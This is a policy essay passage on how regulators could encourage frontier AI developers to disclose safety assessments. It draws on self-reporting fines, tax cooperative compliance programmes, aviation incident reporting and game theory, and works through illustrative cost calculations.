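Regulators can make disclosure cheaper by reducing the fine for a company that reports its own violation. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction should be. In their model, an authority examines people with probability *p* and fines offenders an amount *s*. Offenders who keep quiet expect to pay *ps*, so they will report if the penalty for reporting is no higher than that.

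Suppose that an authority supervises 100 companies, examines one in ten at a cost of $1 million each, and fines offenders $100 million. An offender that stays silent expects to lose $10 million, so the authority sets the penalty for self-reporting at $10 million. A company that would gain $15 million by breaking the rule still breaks it, and one that would gain $5 million still does not, so the deterrent is as strong as before. If 20 companies break the rule, all 20 report it, and the authority examines one in ten of the other 80, it conducts eight examinations instead of ten and saves $2 million. Offenders that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a certain $10 million instead of facing a 10% chance of a $100 million fine.

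The model also shows why complete forgiveness is a bad idea. If companies faced no penalty for violations they reported, more of them would report, but they could also break the rule and escape punishment by reporting it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested "safe harbours", which protect those who disclose information from liability, and warned that AI companies might otherwise have strong reasons to suppress it. A safe harbour could protect a company from liability for disclosing information while leaving it liable for any wrongdoing the information revealed.

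When a violation is unlikely to be discovered, the discount for reporting it has to be very large. If California has a 5% chance of discovering a violation with a maximum fine of $1 million, a developer that reports itself should pay no more than $50,000. A fine that small hardly matters, so the developer will think mainly about the lawsuits that could follow its report.

Kaplow and Shavell's approach of reducing fines for self-reporting suits incident reports better than risk assessments. A developer whose agents broke into another company has done something it can report, but one with an alarming test result may not have broken any rule, so there would be no fine to reduce. For the approach to cover such results, the law would first have to make withholding them an offence.

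The people within a developer also have different interests. In a model by Angelucci and Han, employers and employees can each report misconduct. The best policy in the model partially reduces the fine for an employer that reports its employees, but punishes those employees in full. Existing corporate schemes often shield the employees too. Full punishment makes sense for someone who falsified a test, but an engineer who expects it for an honest mistake will be less willing to record the mistake.

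### How opponents can both gain

De Simone, Sansing and Seidman (2013), in *When are enhanced relationship tax compliance programs mutually beneficial?*, modelled how a company and a tax authority can both gain from a cooperative programme, even though each dollar of tax that one gains the other loses. The company chooses which doubtful positions to claim, and the authority chooses which to challenge. In the programme, the company is less likely than outside it to claim positions with weak legal support, and the authority is less likely to challenge positions with strong support. Both therefore spend less on disputes, and they can share the saving.

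In an invented example, an ordinary audit costs the company and the authority $300,000 each, and an early review costs them $100,000 each, saving $400,000 in total. If the company pays $150,000 more tax in the programme because it drops some weak claims, it still gains $50,000, and the authority gains $350,000. But if the company would pay $250,000 more tax, it would lose $50,000 by joining, so it stays out, even though the early review would still have saved the two sides $400,000 in total. A 2012 draft of the paper identified this kind of failure, in which one party refuses to enter a programme that would benefit society.

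*The Effects of Cooperative Compliance on Firms' Tax Risk* (Eberhartinger and Zieser, 2021) lists two of the cooperative compliance model's conditions: reviewing a tax position early must cost no more than auditing it later, and the programme's overall cost must be low. The IRS's Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) probably failed the first condition, since its cases took more staff hours than traditional audits.

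De Simone and colleagues also found that both sides gain more from a programme when the tax authority is better at finding doubtful positions. Austria was a favourable place to try one because its tax authority audits nearly every year of a large company's accounts, though often years late. Eberhartinger and Zieser compared survey answers from nine of the 13 companies in Austria's pilot with answers from 31 large companies outside it. Participants reported a much larger gain in certainty than the others did, and smaller increases in tax risk and compliance costs. The officials' early opinions were not legally binding, but both sides generally kept to them.

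An AI regulator might therefore offer useful certainty without issuing a formal licence. But the Austrian evidence is thin. It comes from nine companies' perceptions, and the participants seem to have had better risk management before they joined. Austria also excluded financial institutions and the largest manufacturing groups because their businesses were too complex. Frontier developers are probably more similar to the excluded companies than to those Austria admitted.

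In the United States, companies with moderate tax uncertainty were the most likely to join CAP, according to research that Eberhartinger and Zieser cite. This may be because companies with little uncertainty had little to gain and those with a great deal had too much to reveal. Compliance Week reported a study in which participants cut their tax reserves by an average of over $14.5 million more than other companies. A tax expert told the magazine that companies in CAP were probably "leaving some money on the table" by settling quickly. A safety regulator could likewise expect the developers with the most alarming documents to be the least interested in joining.

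### An illustrative calculation

A simplified formula shows how these considerations might add up for an AI developer. The developer discloses a document before release if

*B + pF > D + L*

where *B* is the value of early certainty, *p* is the chance that the regulator would otherwise discover what the developer withheld, *F* is the fine, *D* is the cost of delay, and *L* is the expected cost of leaks and lawsuits. Suppose that *B* is $10 million, *D* is $50 million and *L* is $20 million. These figures are invented. Disclosure costs the developer $70 million and gives it $10 million worth of certainty, so it will disclose only if the expected fine for silence, *pF*, exceeds $60 million.

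| Fine | Chance of discovery above which the developer discloses |
|---|---:|
| $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation | Never |
| $120 million, a tenth of the EU maximum for this developer | 50% |
| $1.2 billion, the EU maximum of 3% on a turnover of $40 billion | 5% |

With a $1 million fine, the developer would stay silent even if it were sure the regulator would find out. California would need to prove more than 60 separate violations to make disclosure the better choice. In the EU, a modest chance of discovery is enough to make the developer disclose, but only if it expects the Commission to impose a fine close to the maximum.

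Reducing the cost of disclosure can work as well as raising the fine. If a quicker review cut *D* to $10 million and better legal protection cut *L* to $5 million, the $1.2 billion fine would be enough if the chance of discovery were above about 0.4%. If *D* were $5 million and *L* were $4 million, the developer would disclose even without the threat of a fine.

The formula leaves out any penalty the regulator might impose for what the document reveals. A $100 million penalty would raise the chance of discovery needed under the EU maximum from 5% to about 13%. The formula also treats disclosure as all or nothing, though a developer can send four assessments and withhold the fifth. And the developer has to guess *p*, because it can't know whether an employee will talk to the authorities or an accident will lead investigators to the file.

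Some of the missing factors favour disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders may notice vulnerabilities the developer has overlooked, and that openness can reassure the developer's board and safety staff. Motives other than money matter too. Kirchler and Hoelzl (2018) note that audits and fines explain only part of how taxpayers behave.

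Harm to others is the most important thing missing from a developer's own gains and losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, with its competitors bearing most of the losses. It compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. A developer that considers only the harm to itself will disclose less than is good for the industry, and the public has still more to lose. Developers might therefore be better off if all of them had a duty to disclose, even if each would prefer to stay silent.

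### Does the exchange work for AI?

A tax authority can offer certainty because a court can decide how much tax is owed, but there is no agreed standard for when an AI model is safe enough. The law professor Yonathan Arbel notes in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general abilities, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. A regulator could approve a model and discover a month later that it had a dangerous ability nobody had tested for.

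The regulator therefore cannot honestly promise that a model is safe. It could promise to answer by a fixed date, to accept a particular set of tests for a particular version, and not to fine the developer later for a risk that the developer fully described and the regulator accepted. These promises would have to lapse if the model changed materially or new evidence appeared. That is less than a tax ruling provides, but more than the AI Office now gives a developer that sends it a Model Report.

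An AI regulator's mistakes are also harder to correct than a tax authority's. If the IRS wrongly accepts the American equivalent of the invented company's €10 million deduction, the government loses a few million in tax, which it may be able to collect later. If a regulator wrongly accepts the release of a model whose weights anyone can download, nobody can retrieve the copies. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not the instructions the model has already given to an attacker. An AI regulator therefore often can't check a trusted company lightly and fix errors afterwards, as tax officials can.

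AI developers also lose far more from delay than companies in the tax programmes, which lose almost nothing from it. CAP reviews completed transactions while the company carries on with its business, and the tax return isn't due until the following year. A review before an AI release keeps the product off the market while competitors sell theirs, and this delay is the largest loss in the calculation above.

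Tax authorities also had audit powers and secrecy laws long before they offered companies lighter supervision. The AI Office has both, but has used its powers only since August 2026. American officials mostly have neither for full safety assessments. A company that faces hardly any supervision has little reason to disclose documents in exchange for less of it.

According to The Next Web, five companies account for the vast majority of frontier AI development. A regulator could therefore assign experienced staff to each of them, much as the Dutch authority did with very large businesses. But it could not easily expel one from a cooperative programme, because it would lose early sight of a large part of the industry. With so few companies, it would also struggle to warn developers about a flaw without revealing whose model had it. Measuring whether the programme worked would be difficult too,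 because five companies are too few for a comparison group.

A developer that gets away with hiding a dangerous flaw from regulators may still suffer from it later, whereas a company that gets away with an improper tax deduction keeps the money. This difference makes it easier for developers and regulators to cooperate. Both want to avoid a disaster, although a developer racing its competitors may accept a higher risk of one.

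### What a regulator could offer instead

A faster review is probably the most valuable reward for disclosing. If a 30-day review costs the developer $50 million, or about $1.7 million a day, finishing in ten days would save it about $33 million. The regulator could offer a faster review to developers that submit test results and safeguard reviews as their staff write them, since officials would have read most of the file before the final version arrived.

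Confidentiality and a federal rule on selective waiver would reduce the expected cost of leaks and lawsuits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also suggests sharing different levels of detail with different audiences. Other developers might learn how a failure could happen, while only a trusted technical body would see the detailed scenario and figures. The paper describes the general structure of a risk model as often more useful to others than its exact numbers, and less sensitive.

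Governments can also use their spending to encourage disclosure. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. He designed it to reward leadership in safety, but a government could require full disclosure from companies that join. He also suggests tax credits and public awards, and argues that rewards are more realistic than mandates while American politics is hostile to regulation.

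Arbel cites a US workplace safety programme as evidence that recognition works. Its members may fly a special flag and have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. This is weak evidence, because safe workplaces are more likely to join. Rewarding openness through procurement carries a further risk, because a government could also use its purchasing power to punish a developer over something unrelated. Arbel's own example of how much federal purchasing matters is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War.

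Any reward for disclosure should depend on whether the documents are complete, whatever level of risk they report. If only developers that reported low risks received contracts, their staff would have a reason to understate risks.

Companies that already do well by staying silent may turn down all these offers. In *Forcing Cooperation*, Holmes (2011) expected large American taxpayers to do this and proposed making refusal less attractive. Companies that refused to cooperate would face stricter standards and penalties regardless of fault, while those that cooperated would get early answers, a more lenient liability standard and lower costs. She drew on Raskolnikov's *Revealing Choices*, which suggested that the choice between two regimes could reveal which taxpayers were gaming the system.

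An AI developer that submitted its documents early might get a ten-day review and reduced fines for honest mistakes, while one that waited would face a 60-day review and full fines. A reckless developer with tidy paperwork could choose the easier track, so the regulator would still have to check some of the files against raw test logs. The regulator also shouldn't reduce a developer's liability to people its model injures, because the developer could then become less careful even as it disclosed more.

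### How repeated dealings build or destroy trust

Developers and regulators deal with each other again with every new model, which gives both a reason to cooperate. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* uses game theory to study when cooperation can last, even though firms are tempted to evade the law and agencies are tempted to enforce it strictly against everyone.

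Suppose a good relationship with the regulator saves a developer $10 million per release. Hiding one bad assessment would save it $35 million, but would end the relationship if the regulator found out. A developer that expects six more releases and is sure the regulator will find out has $60 million to lose, so it discloses. If it expects only two more, it has $20 million to lose, so it hides the assessment. It also hides the assessment if it expects six more releases but thinks the regulator has only an even chance of finding out, because the expected loss falls to $30 million.

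A developer that believes its next model will put it permanently ahead of its competitors may not care much about later releases. Political change also gives developers less reason to consider them. CAISI renegotiated its first agreements after a change of president and lost a director after four days, so a developer has little assurance that future officials will honour an understanding reached with current ones. Published rules and multi-year appointments would give more assurance than good personal relations.

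The regulator can also lose developers' trust by basing a large fine on a document that one of them volunteered. Even if the fine were justified, other developers would notice and might send less next time. The opposite mistake is to let concealment go unpunished, as the IRS did with some companies in CAP. *Non-Cooperative Compliance in the Corporate Tax Audit* (2020), a critical study, mentions an insider's allegation that Wal-Mart gained tax avoidance benefits through the programme. Even an unproven allegation can damage public trust when outsiders can't read the file.

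A regulator can reduce both risks by announcing in advance how it will treat disclosures. It might promise lower fines for problems that a developer reports promptly, full fines for those it conceals, and immediate action in either case if people are in danger. It then has to keep that promise in the first serious case. Developers also have to earn trust. OpenAI waited weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare access, so Australian officials have good reason to check its next report more closely.

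### Would staff write less candidly?

The employee who objected to the invented risk assessment might write, "I think the four trials we discounted were real failures." If she knows that a regulator will read this, she may soften it, or her manager may ask her to raise such objections by phone. The file would then no longer be useful to the regulator, and the developer would lose a record that its own leaders need. But she might also write more frankly, since an official could take her objection seriously when her manager did not.

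Evidence from other industries suggests that access does not always end candour. Textron's spreadsheets were still frank years after the Arthur Young ruling let the IRS read auditors' workpapers. But Textron is only one company. It believed the law protected its own papers, the IRS rarely asked for such documents, and Textron had less freedom than an AI developer to leave things out.

Data breaches are a less encouraging example. After Capital One had to give its breach report to customers who were suing it, other companies had an obvious reason to ask for shorter reports or spoken briefings. Developers may fear private lawsuits more than they fear the regulator, so keeping legal advice in a separate, protected memo could make them much more candid in the rest of the file.

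Aviation deals with the problem by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots and others send accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the accounts. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that influenced SB 53, mentions these immunity provisions and the danger of "reporting fatigue".

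The system shows that people will describe their own errors to a government body under the right conditions. But a company's assessment of its most important product has far more commercial value than a pilot's report about one flight. The number of reports also cannot show how many mistakes pilots did not report.

An AI regulator could separate the review of safety assessments from enforcement. A testing institute could read the full assessments and report only serious dangers, missing documents and signs of deception to enforcement staff. This would slow enforcement somewhat. The institute would also need a firm legal duty to report these problems, because otherwise it might keep quiet to protect its relationship with developers.

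The law can also make vague writing risky. It could require each assessment to include the test results, known weaknesses and any written objections from staff. It could also set a higher fine for leaving something out than for reporting bad news. Random samples of raw logs would help, because nobody can soften them with careful wording. The law would need to protect employees from dismissal for what they write in an assessment, as well as for contacting the authorities.

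A narrower protection could limit how the regulator uses candid opinions. The employee's sentence about the four trials would not count as the company's admission that its model was unsafe, but the regulator could still obtain the trial logs and use them as evidence. If the protection extended to such evidence, a developer could keep damaging facts out of a later case by putting them into an assessment.

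Regulators should also avoid asking for too much. Staff who have to write a new report for every minor change will start copying the last one, so regulators would usually do better to request the documents that the developer's own leaders already use. Embedded evaluators could tell them whether those documents match what employees say, and whether staff have begun to keep difficult discussions out of writing.
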